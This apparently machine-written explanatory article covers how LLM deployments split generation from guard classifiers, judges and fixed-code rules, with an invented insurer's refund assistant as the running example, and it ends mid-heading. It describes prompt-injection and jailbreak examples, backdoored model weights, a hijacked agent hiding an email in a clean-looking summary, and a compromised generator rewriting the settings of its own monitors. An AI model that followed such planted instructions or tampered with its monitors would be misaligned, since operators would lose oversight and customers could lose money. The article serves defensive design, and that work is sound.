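# Separate generator, classifier and judge models in LLM deployments, and whether the monitors hold when the main model is compromised

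## The three roles and the ways a main model can be compromised

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies build LLMs into customer service, search and office software. In many deployments, one model writes the answer, while other models and some ordinary code check the input and output. These checks are worth little if someone who misleads the first model can also manipulate the checks.

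The generator is the main model, which writes the answer or proposes an action. A guard classifier is a model, usually smaller than the generator, that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not; vendors often sell it as an "AI firewall". A judge is a model that scores the generator's output against source documents or a written policy. A rule layer is a check in fixed code, such as a pattern match or a comparison of two fields. A monitor is any of these three checks on the generator. Vendors use the terms more loosely. For example, *LLM judge in Guardrails*, a manual page from the data-platform company Cloudera, describes a judge that screens users' messages before they reach the generator, which elsewhere is a guard classifier's job.

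### One request, from message to refund

Take an invented insurer with an assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions from the insurer's policy documents and can issue refunds. A customer writes that she bought travel cover on Monday, cancelled it on Wednesday and would like her premium back. She attaches an email from her travel agent. The premium was £84, and the policy wording allows a full refund within 14 days. (All figures about the insurer are illustrative.)

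Her message goes first to a guard classifier, which looks for unsafe content, personal data and prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text so that the generator will obey them as if they came from the user or operator. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, the software then allows the message, alters it (for example, by masking a card number the customer pasted in) or rejects it. After a rejection, the customer gets a fixed reply and the generator never receives the message. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark of injection detectors, that a mistaken block by the classifier is final for that input, whereas a generator that wrongly refuses may still answer after some rephrasing or further reasoning.

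The insurer must also decide whether the generator waits for the verdict. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* offers both a blocking check, which makes the generator wait, and a parallel one, which saves time but risks wasted work. Cloudflare, a network company, sells a firewall that sits in front of any model and runs its personal-data and unsafe-topic checks side by side. According to Radwan and Deschamps in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, each analysis has a hard limit of two seconds, after which the product uses only the checks that have finished. Ignoring a slow check may be tolerable for a question about travel cover, but it is a poor rule for a payment.

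The assistant's software next fetches the travel wording and opens the attached email. Either could contain text that the insurer did not write, so a monitor checks both before they reach the generator. Cloudera's default settings for this check give 60 of 100 points to the absence of planted instructions and 40 to the absence of malicious content or phishing links. If the monitor blocks a document, the insurer's software drops it and either lets the generator work from the rest or passes the case to staff.

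The generator then drafts a reply and proposes a refund call, a structured request with a policy number, an amount and an account. No monitor acts during drafting. The operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, set out what the assistant may promise. Microsoft, introducing its Agent Control Specification (a standard format for rules about what AI agents may do), calls such instructions useful but unenforceable, because they are in the same stream of text as the customer's message and the fetched documents.

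A guard classifier then screens the draft for unsafe text and for personal data, such as another customer's address. If it flags a passage, the software removes the passage or sends a fixed reply instead. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence system for agents, treats this check as the last enforcement point before the user and says it may stop a bad answer even after an attack has influenced the agent. The judge then compares the draft with the travel wording. It checks whether the 14-day period is in the wording and whether the draft is grounded, meaning that it promises nothing the wording does not support. Cloudera's judges return a score from 0 to 100 and block anything below a threshold, by default between 70 and 75 depending on the judge. If the draft fails, the insurer's software asks the generator for a new one, and after a second failure it sends the case to staff.

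The refund call needs its own check because the insurer may never recover money sent to the wrong account, whereas it can correct a wrong sentence later. The rule layer handles most of this check by comparing the amount with the premium in the billing record, and the account with the one that paid. A model can check things that fixed code cannot easily assess. *MAS-Guard* (2026), for example, separately checks whether the user's intent and the context support an action that changes something. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives each proposed call one of three verdicts: pass, block or corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the call is permanently blocked and a human receives an alert with the full history. In Microsoft's specification, by contrast, classifiers and judges supply evidence, and a policy in fixed code uses it to decide whether to allow,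 warn, deny or escalate. This seems the sounder arrangement for refunds, because wording that sways a judge has no effect on a comparison of two account numbers.

However, the refund call is also where monitoring most easily has a gap. In the documentation for its Foundry platform, Microsoft lists four places for a check (user input, tool call, tool response and output) and warns that tool calls go unscanned if the customer has not configured a check there. OpenAI cautions that in a chain of agents, input checks run only on the first agent and output checks only on the one that gives the final answer, so validation belongs next to the tool with the side effect. Some designs deliberately skip checks on individual calls. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) holds back the final reply and examines the whole run once, because a long task can involve hundreds of calls and checking each one would slow the agent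 noticeably. That is reasonable for an assistant that only looks things up, but at the insurer, the £84 refund would have been paid before the check began.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) states the general principle that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. If the assistant could also reach the payment system by running code that opens its own network connection, it could bypass the refund check, however accurate the check was.

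### Misses and false alarms

Even when a monitor runs, it can miss an attack or flag something harmless. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the insurer's guard classifier screens 10,000 messages in a week and 100 of them contain an injection.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with an injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

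The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor lets through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases that it blocks or flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Research papers such as *PVDetector* (2026) usually call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

More than half of the 189 blocked messages came from customers who had done nothing wrong, even though both figures look respectable. The share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer. With 10 injections in 10,000 messages instead of 100, the same two rates yield 9 catches and about 100 false alarms. A deployment that screens every tool output will see far more harmless outputs than injected ones, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, compares them by the share of attacks they catch at a false alarm rate of 1%.

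Many monitors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold. A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so a vendor's miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The miss rate also covers only the attacks tested. Shire and Kim, for example, use a fixed set of attacks and give the attacker no feedback from the detector. A 10% miss rate against the fixed set may be a poor guide to how the monitor performs against someone who keeps trying until a message gets through.

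### Three kinds of compromise

A generator is compromised when the operator can no longer trust its output. This can happen in three ways, which call for different defences.

The most familiar way to compromise the generator is to steer it with text during a session. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes cases by who supplies the text. In direct prompt injection, the user gives instructions that compete with the more trusted ones from the application's designer. For example, a customer might tell the insurer's assistant to forget its instructions and answer only in rhyme. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it aims to get output that the model's restrictions rule out. A customer might present a request for an insulting joke about a rival insurer as a scene in a play. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who controls something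 the model will read, and the victim is often the user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. At the insurer, the travel agent's email could carry such a line.

David C's title refers to an older flaw, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can eliminate that flaw by marking which part of a query is data, so that the database never executes it. An LLM enforces no such boundary inside its prompt; it predicts the next fragment of text from everything in the prompt. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system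 can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, for the third year running. Recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects practitioners' concern more than actual losses.

The best measurement of how often indirect prompt injection works comes from a public contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and computer use. About 8,650 attempts succeeded, roughly 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.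 The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, so the paper presents its results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world.

In that contest, the harmful action alone was usually not enough for an attack to succeed. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the organisers used two checks: fixed code compared the agent's actions with the target, and a judge model scored the visible reply. Every scenario that scored the reply required it to show no trace of the attack. In one of them, the agent marked an email about an important deadline as read and returned an ordinary-looking summary that omitted it. For the insurer, this means that an output check on the reply could pass a polite and accurate message about cooling-off periods while the refund went to a stranger.

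This kind of steering lasts as long as the text stays in the generator's context. That may be one conversation, but a doctored file in the insurer's document store would affect every customer whose question retrieved it.

The problem can also be in the generator itself, in its training or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour). Training can go wrong by accident, or an attacker can slip material into the training data or publish a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. NIST notes that an attacker may need to poison only a relatively small part of the data, and that researchers have found backdoors that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Organisations often cannot audit weights as they can source code. An insurer that built its assistant on a backdoored model might see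 months of correct answers until a claim named a certain repair firm. The input check would have little to detect, because a firm's name is not an injection. Only the checks on the answer and the refund could catch the problem, and starting a fresh session would not remove the backdoor.

The remaining kind of compromise depends on permissions. An agent, meaning a generator that calls tools and acts on the results, may hold credentials for the systems around it. Suppose the insurer's engineers let the assistant run code on the server that also stores the judge's threshold, the guard classifier's settings and the logs. A generator influenced by an injected document, or one with a backdoor, could then change the checks on its own work. NIST lists arbitrary code execution among the risks of a hijacked agent. Its general advice is to treat the model as an untrusted component and to design the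 system on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output. Engineers following that advice would not give the assistant access to the judge's settings.

Access to the monitors matters because a monitor can be tampered with as well as fooled. A fooled monitor runs as intended but returns the wrong answer. In a tampered monitor, someone or the generator has changed the code, weights or settings the operator installed. Computer security has long had a standard that separates these failures. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, an entry from NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires a reference monitor (the mechanism that enforces an operating system's access rules) to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. A rule layer of a few dozen lines can plausibly meet all three conditions. A guard classifier or a judge cannot strictly meet the last,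 because nobody can test a neural network on every text it might receive, so the operator should expect it to be fooled sometimes.

The remedies differ. Better training data, a second monitor or an independent record to check against may help if the judge is fooled, but not if the generator can rewrite the judge's settings. Preventing that requires separate credentials and configuration that the generator cannot write to. An operator investigating a bad refund can often tell the cases apart by running the same input through a clean copy of the monitor. If the clean copy makes the same mistake, the monitor was probably fooled. If it blocks the refund, the operator should find out what changed. If the logs are intact and show that no monitor received the call, the fault is in where the monitor was placed.

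However, models with separate credentials can still make the same mistakes. NIST warns that models used as detectors are also open to attack and may have correlated failures with the models they monitor. Whether separate models check answers better than one model reviewing its own is a different question from whether the checks still work when the generator is compromised. A judge might catch nearly every honest mistake about cooling-off periods and still pass a false statement that somebody had worded to get past it.

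## Deciding which checks to take out of the generator

The insurer's cheapest option is to have no separate checks. Its engineers could add a paragraph to the system prompt telling the generator to ignore instructions in attachments, keep other customers' data out of its replies and promise only what the travel policy's wording supports. Generators often resist attacks unaided, and about 97% of attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' contest failed. A separate check is worth paying for only if it does something that these instructions cannot.

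### The case for a separate checker

A separate checker can have a single task. A guard classifier, for example, might only decide whether an email contains instructions aimed at the assistant, so it has no customer request to complete. The generator has to read the complaint, find the right clause, draft a courteous reply and perhaps arrange a refund. If it also runs the check, it may have to stop when the rest of its prompt pushes it to complete the request.

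One small test suggests that narrow questions help. *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, a newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, describes how an engineer used Jev, a model that picks from set answers instead of writing text, to decide whether computer commands were safe to run. Splitting one vague question into several narrow ones, and combining the answers in code, cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%. The engineer used only 130 hand-built commands and did not try the same scheme with another kind of model, so the size of the gain may differ in other settings.

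A separate checker can also have its own threshold. The insurer could be strict with emails that lead to a refund and lenient with questions about ski cover, which is hard to do with a generator that simply answers or refuses. But the operator has to set the threshold, and Saha (2026) notes in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave it at the default of 0.50 without checking whether that suits the task.

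The insurer can update a classifier when a new kind of injection appears, without retesting every answer the generator gives, but someone has to do the updating. *Output guardrails*, a design record for the UK government's GOV.UK Chat, lists accuracy and tailored responses as the advantages of a custom-trained model, and the running cost, the retraining and the need for a large training set as the disadvantages.

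A checker doesn't need tools, so a planted instruction that fools a guard classifier results in a wrong verdict, while the same instruction can cause a generator with access to a payment tool to send money.

Finally, small checkers are fast and inexpensive to run. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes a classifier with 142 million weights that takes about 39 milliseconds to check each tool response on an ordinary processor, whereas guard models with 7 or 8 billion weights need a graphics processor. The small classifier cut attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points across three generator families and flagged none of the realistic harmless responses held back for testing. Its developers also built the benchmark, so an outside test might show weaker results.

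### The case against

A small model may not understand what a larger one reads or writes. This has mattered more since September 2026, when several companies began selling decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of composing text. The operator writes the question and the permitted answers with each request, so one model can serve as a guard classifier or as a judge. Goldstuck, in *Decision engines are the next big hype*, gives Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text), against $4 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. If the insurer screens 10,000 messages a week at 2,000 tokens each, it would pay 84 cents a week for Jev or $80 for Sol, plus Sol's output charges. At this illustrative volume, one wrongly paid £84 refund would cost more than the insurer saves in a week by using Jev. Only a company that screens millions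 of tool outputs would have reason to choose on price.

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which the software company Red Hat published on 2 October 2026, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay. Red Hat has an interest in the outcome because it and NVIDIA develop and support NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework for such checks (Red Hat, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, 2026).

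Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* gives direct evidence on whether small models understand enough. Abnormal, an email-security company with its own detectors, ran 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on hard cases from its production system. Larger models generally scored higher, and general-purpose LLMs scored highest. Abnormal then set each model's threshold so that 99% of the emails it flagged were attacks. At that threshold, most models, including every open model Abnormal ran itself, caught only a small fraction of the attacks. The exception was OpenAI's decision model, which caught most of the attacks that a leading LLM caught and was much cheaper and faster.

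Abnormal's example of a hard case is deciding whether a supplier would really change its bank details partway through an invoice thread. The insurer faces the same question when a travel agent's email names a new account for the refund. According to techtrenches.dev, Jev's maker admits that the model also counts unreliably, loses accuracy on multi-step questions, and drifts as irrelevant material accumulates. A question such as "did she cancel within 14 days of buying?" should therefore go to code that subtracts the two dates.

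Each further check also adds delay and false alarms. Three checks that each wrongly stop 1% of ordinary messages will together stop nearly 3%, if their mistakes are independent. For the insurer's 9,900 ordinary messages a week, that means about 294 false alarms instead of the 99 from a single check.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much defenses reduce task success on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With no attack under way, a GPT-4o agent completed 83.0% of the tasks without a defense, 41.5% with an injection detector, and 74.1% with a sanitizer, an LLM that removes suspicious instructions from each tool output and passes on the rest. Some of the difference between the two defenses may arise because a detector flags the whole text, while a sanitizer removes only the suspicious sentence.

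The same experiment shows that stacking checks can reduce task success. The sanitizer alone cut attack success from 57.7% to zero. Adding a second LLM, which stripped unnecessary data from outgoing tool calls, could not reduce attacks further, and it lowered task success from 74.1% to 58.4%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks weak, so the second check might have stopped stronger attacks that the sanitizer missed.

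In *Same Model, Different Hat*, written for the security vendor HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz (2025) found that the same text can mislead both a generator and its checker when both are built on the same kind of model.

Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99% of attacks has failed, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. This is persuasive for determined attackers with a lot to gain, but less so for the clumsy attempts that any public assistant attracts, where a 99% catch rate saves a good deal of staff time. The insurer can use such a classifier as long as it is not the only safeguard between an email and a payment.

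### Four ways to make a check

The generator can check itself with almost no extra compute, and it can see the whole conversation. But that conversation includes any text an attacker has planted, and a generator with a backdoor would be judging its own output. Self-checking is worth keeping as a first layer against ordinary mistakes and plainly unsafe requests, though it gives little protection once an attacker has compromised the generator.

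A second call to the same base model is better, because the engineers choose what goes into it. They can supply the draft and the policy wording and leave out the customer's message and the email. The checker can interpret the text as well as the generator can, but it has the same weights, so both may have the same backdoor or habitually misread the same clause. It also costs as much per token as the generator. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of defences against indirect injection, found that using an LLM to check an agent's actions at runtime adds substantial delay and uses many more tokens.

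A check that runs on a different model doesn't share the generator's weights, but the two models' suppliers may have trained them on much of the same text. The operator can find out how often the models fail together only by measuring it. The operator can choose a small model for speed or a large one for better understanding.

Fixed code is the cheapest option, and no wording can change the rule it applies. Red Hat's guide describes the simplest check as any function that returns yes or no about a text, such as whether it exceeds 100 characters. Fixed code only works for rules that someone can write down.

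Code and models also combine well. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system in which code approves any tool call that matches an expected pattern, and only the rest go to an isolated review. Tasks took 10.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds without protection.

The right choice depends on the risk:

- **Injection** suits a different model. Attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, which defeats a list of patterns, and the generator is the very model they are trying to steer.
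- **Unsafe content** also suits a small, different model, because the categories are broad and change slowly. The generator's trained refusals make a useful second layer.
- **Personal data** suits fixed code where the data has a format, as card numbers do. Names and health details need a model.
- **Groundedness** needs a reader about as capable as the writer, because the judge has to follow exceptions and definitions across a policy document. A different large model is preferable, and a second call to the same one is an acceptable economy if the worry is honest error.
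- **Policy** divides in two. Code should handle dates, amounts and limits, and a judge should handle whether a sentence amounts to a promise.

OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit divided its checks similarly when it came out in October 2025. According to McCauley and Schulz's list, it used an LLM to detect jailbreaks, prompt injection, off-topic requests and unsupported claims, but not to detect personal data or web links or to moderate inputs.

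### Separating by skill and separating by privilege

All of these choices separate the work by skill, giving each check to whatever performs it best, but they do not change what the generator may read or do. If the guard classifier misses a planted line in the travel agent's email, the line still reaches a model that can issue refunds. Separating by privilege means that no model both reads untrusted text and has tools, so the protection no longer depends on recognising the attack.

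Willison (2023) set out the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It combines a privileged model with tools, a quarantined model without them, and a controller that is ordinary software. Suppose the customer asks the insurer's assistant to confirm the cancellation date in the attached email.

1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model, which replies with a command to open the email.
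2. The controller opens the email and stores the text under a label, VAR1. The privileged model receives only the label.
3. The privileged model issues a command to extract the date from VAR1. The controller gives the email text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model writes "You cancelled on VAR2", and the controller fills in the date on its way to the customer.

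An instruction planted in the email can corrupt the date, but it cannot reach the model that issues refunds. Willison allows one exception to the ban on passing text back to that model. If the quarantined model must choose from fixed categories, such as "cancelled", "not cancelled" and "unclear", the controller can check that the answer is one of the three and pass it on. The answer may still be wrong, but it cannot contain a new instruction.

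Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Some tasks also stop working. If a customer attaches a letter and writes "please do what this asks", the privileged model cannot plan the steps because it is not allowed to read the letter.

The pattern also assumes that the user is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but wrong for an insurer, whose customers may paste in hostile text or want refunds they are not owed. Quarantining attachments protects an honest customer from a dishonest travel agent but does nothing to stop a dishonest customer.

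Another flaw is that an attacker can misdirect a payment without altering the plan. Suppose the customer asks for her refund to go to the account named in the email. The privileged model plans the right steps, but a planted line in the email causes the quarantined model to extract the attacker's account number, so the refund goes to the wrong person.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this. Willison's 2025 commentary explains that the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs it, calling the quarantined model when it needs to extract something. The interpreter also tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. At the insurer, the policy could require a refund account to come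 from the billing record. Any value taken or computed from an email carries the email's tag, so an account number from an email would fail the check, however convincing the email was.

### What CaMeL costs

Reports of CaMeL's effect on usefulness vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable with that of an unprotected agent, but most measurements are less favorable. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite CaMeL's published figure of 53.6% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, compared with the 83.0% they measured without protection. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival system, reports 35.4% with CaMeL and 48.3% without protection on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with CaMeL using about seven times as many tokens.

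In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models as teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code for tool outputs it has not seen, so the engineers had to document the format of every output in advance.

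The loss is larger for agents that normally check the current state before each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to write a complete branching plan before the agent acted, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Delay may matter more to a customer waiting in a chat window. ToolFence's developers measured 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 without it. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11.5 without it for one model, and 105 and 14 for another. Both sets of figures come from developers of competing defences, but both show slowdowns within the range of roughly seven to fourteen times.

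In return, average attack success in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. Without protection, attack success rates were 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 0% for GPT-5.5. Operators with recent models may still benefit from the protection, despite losing 13 points of usefulness, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general robustness.

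The remaining 0.2% came from messages between agents. If the insurer had one agent for documents and another for payments, each with its own CaMeL, text from a document could enter the request that the first agent sends to the second, which would treat it as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded after the change, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

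Some ways to limit privilege take less compute. DRIFT's comparison includes a defence that gives the agent only a few of the available tools. With this defence, the agent completed 50.4% of tasks, slightly more than without it, and used fewer tokens. Attack success fell from 30.7% to 7.6%. The insurer could likewise withhold the refund tool until a customer asks for a refund, but the agent would still have the tool if a refund conversation contained a planted instruction.

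### The insurer's choices

Customers would phone rather than wait 80 seconds, so the insurer should not run its whole assistant on CaMeL. It can still borrow CaMeL's idea of having a model without tools read attachments. The rule layer already compares the refund account with the one that paid.

| Check | Generator itself | Same model, second call | Different model | Fixed code | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
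| Injection | Has already read the planted text | May fall for the same text | Fast if small, but misses subtle cases | Catches only known phrases | Small guard classifier, plus a model without tools for attachments |
| Unsafe content | Refuses plain cases at no extra cost | Rarely worth the price | Handles broad categories cheaply | Word lists stop innocent messages | Small guard classifier, with the generator's refusals behind it |
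| Personal data | May repeat what it has read | Exposes the data to another large-model call | Finds names and health details | Finds card and policy numbers | Fixed code, then a small model |
| Groundedness | May repeat its own misreading | Understands the wording, but has the same blind spots | Needs a large model | Compares only figures and dates | A different large model as judge |
| Promises and tone | Competes with pleasing the customer | Workable for honest mistakes | Can apply a written policy | Cannot interpret a sentence | The same judge, with a separate question |
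| Refund amount, date and account | Open to persuasion | Open to persuasion | Open to persuasion | Compares records exactly | Fixed code; staff decide any mismatch |

The judge is the slowest and most expensive addition in the table, so the insurer can reserve it for replies that mention cover or money. A reply about office hours can go out after the small checks alone.

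## Screening for injection and unsafe content with small classifiers

The insurer's engineers have decided to screen for injection and unsafe content with a small guard classifier, but they still have to choose one and decide how suspicious a message must look before the software blocks it. Published scores are less useful for these decisions than they seem, partly because most come from the classifiers' makers and partly because attacks are rare.

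### Three ways to turn text into a verdict

The smallest classifiers are BERT-type encoders, neural networks that convert a passage into a list of numbers but do not generate text. A final layer turns the list into a probability that the passage is an attack. Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a classifier of this type and part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source framework that lets an operator attach scanners to different stages of an agent's work. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, PromptGuard 2 checks user messages and untrusted content such as web pages. The other scanners are a set of pattern rules, a checker for insecure code, and AlignmentCheck, an LLM that audits the agent's reasoning.

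*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced the first Prompt Guard, which was meant to detect both jailbreaks and instructions hidden in third-party data. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain that this wider goal caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted. They trained PromptGuard 2 to detect only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as text that tells a model to ignore its instructions. For the insurer, this means PromptGuard 2 would probably let through a line in the travel agent's email saying "refunds for this booking go to the account below", even when working as designed, because the line uses no such technique.

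The training data combined harmless web text, user prompts and ordinary instructions with known attacks, synthetic attacks and material from tests of earlier versions. Meta tested the models on a private benchmark built from other datasets. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the version with 86 million weights caught 97.5% of English attacks, the version with 22 million caught 88.7%, and the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2%. The first version still scored slightly higher than the 86-million one on AUC, a common measure that averages performance over all thresholds (0.987 against 0.98). Comparing AUC alone would therefore favour a model that misses nearly four in five attacks at a usable threshold. On a data-centre processor, the larger version takes 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19.

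Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. The 86-million-parameter version of PromptGuard cut attack success from 17.6% to 7.5% and barely changed task success (47.7% to 47.0%). AlignmentCheck, running on a much larger model, cut attack success to 2.9% but lowered task success to 43.1%. Using both cut attack success to 1.75% and lowered task success to 42.7%. In a sample log, two AlignmentCheck verdicts took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. The recorded runs contain only one style of attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that PromptGuard may not be enough against more varied ones.

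Meta's Llama Guard models use a different design, in which an LLM writes the verdict. According to *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, each call to Llama Guard 3 puts the conversation into a template that lists 14 categories of hazard, and the model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply. Using these codes, the insurer's software could pass messages about self-harm to a trained member of staff and send a fixed reply to abusive messages.

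The newer Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights. According to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, people labelled its training data, which includes text in several languages and sets of images. In Meta's in-house test of output filtering, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies and flagged 11% of safe ones, according to the model's published description, which NVIDIA also hosts. The test set probably contains more borderline cases than an insurer's traffic does, but an operator should still measure the false alarm rate before switching the model on. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* repeats Meta's finding that Llama Guard 3 outperformed GPT-4 on Meta's internal test, with far fewer false alarms.

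An LLM that gives its verdict in a single word can be as fast as an encoder, because most of an LLM's time on a short answer goes into processing the prompt. *Persona Guardrail* describes a guard that writes one token, meaning allow or block. Its median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. An operator who wants to set a threshold can use the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe" instead of the word itself.

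*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, combines an LLM's understanding with an encoder's speed. The team fine-tuned four Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion weights, to write analyses of risky requests, and then froze the weights. For each new text, the frozen model computes an embedding at the last token, a list of numbers that summarises everything before it. Small networks called heads each reduce the embedding to 64 numbers, then to two, and convert those into a probability for one kind of risk. Five heads cover incoming requests (injection and jailbreaks, malicious code, theft of information, misuse of tools, and waste of computing resources), and two cover replies.

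The frozen model runs once per check and accounts for nearly all the computation. A check takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, depending on the model's size, and raising the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds. The insurer could therefore train a head for a new risk without retraining the others. The same models can write out their reasoning, but this takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds and improves detection by at most 1.3 points. The team suggests keeping this mode for audits and for flagged cases that a person will review.

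To create training data, the team had 74 open LLMs write pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless, that share much of their wording. For example, "Please ignore my previous question" is harmless but resembles an attack. Other models labelled the texts, discarded disputed ones and translated the rest, which left about 935,000 requests and 274,000 replies in 133 languages. The team reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were right. All four models scored at least 94% on the two benchmarks that the team built, and 88% to 91% on a third, adapted from five public datasets. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* gives figures above 94% for all three, which is wrong for the third. The team warns that its results may be inflated because it built both the training data and two of the benchmarks. It also warns that the models examine one message at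 a time, so they cannot detect an attack that develops over a conversation.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Nearly half of the texts in Ant Group's own benchmarks are attacks, and real traffic is nothing like that. Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its classifier detects 90% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. (These figures are illustrative.) It catches 900 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are attacks is

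πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%

At two minutes per flag, staff would need 363 hours to find the 900 attacks. For even half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.09% without missing more attacks, and few classifiers can do that.

A cascade usually takes less compute because the first classifier passes only the requests it flags to a slower, more accurate one. Only the second classifier can block a request. If it confirms 95% of the first classifier's correct flags and 2% of its false alarms, the cascade catches 5% fewer bad requests than the first classifier would alone, but raises 98% fewer false alarms.

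| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| First stage flags | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Second stage also flags | 855 | about 200 | 81% |

The company now blocks about 200 harmless requests instead of 9,990, but the miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. The second stage processes only 1.1% of the traffic, so even if it costs 50 times as much per request as the first, it adds about half to the bill.

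The second stage can't catch the 100 attacks that the first stage missed, because it never receives them. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to flag almost anything doubtful, since a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. The 95% and 2% must also come from a test on messages that the first stage has flagged. The second stage will probably flag a larger share of the harmless messages in that group than of ordinary harmless messages, because something in them has already triggered the first classifier.

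Cascades save time as well as money. LlamaFirewall's code checker, CodeShield, starts with quick pattern matching and sends only suspicious code to a fuller analysis. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that in Meta's own systems the quick check is enough for about 90% of cases, usually taking under 70 milliseconds, while the rest can take more than 300 milliseconds.

### The Constitutional Classifiers

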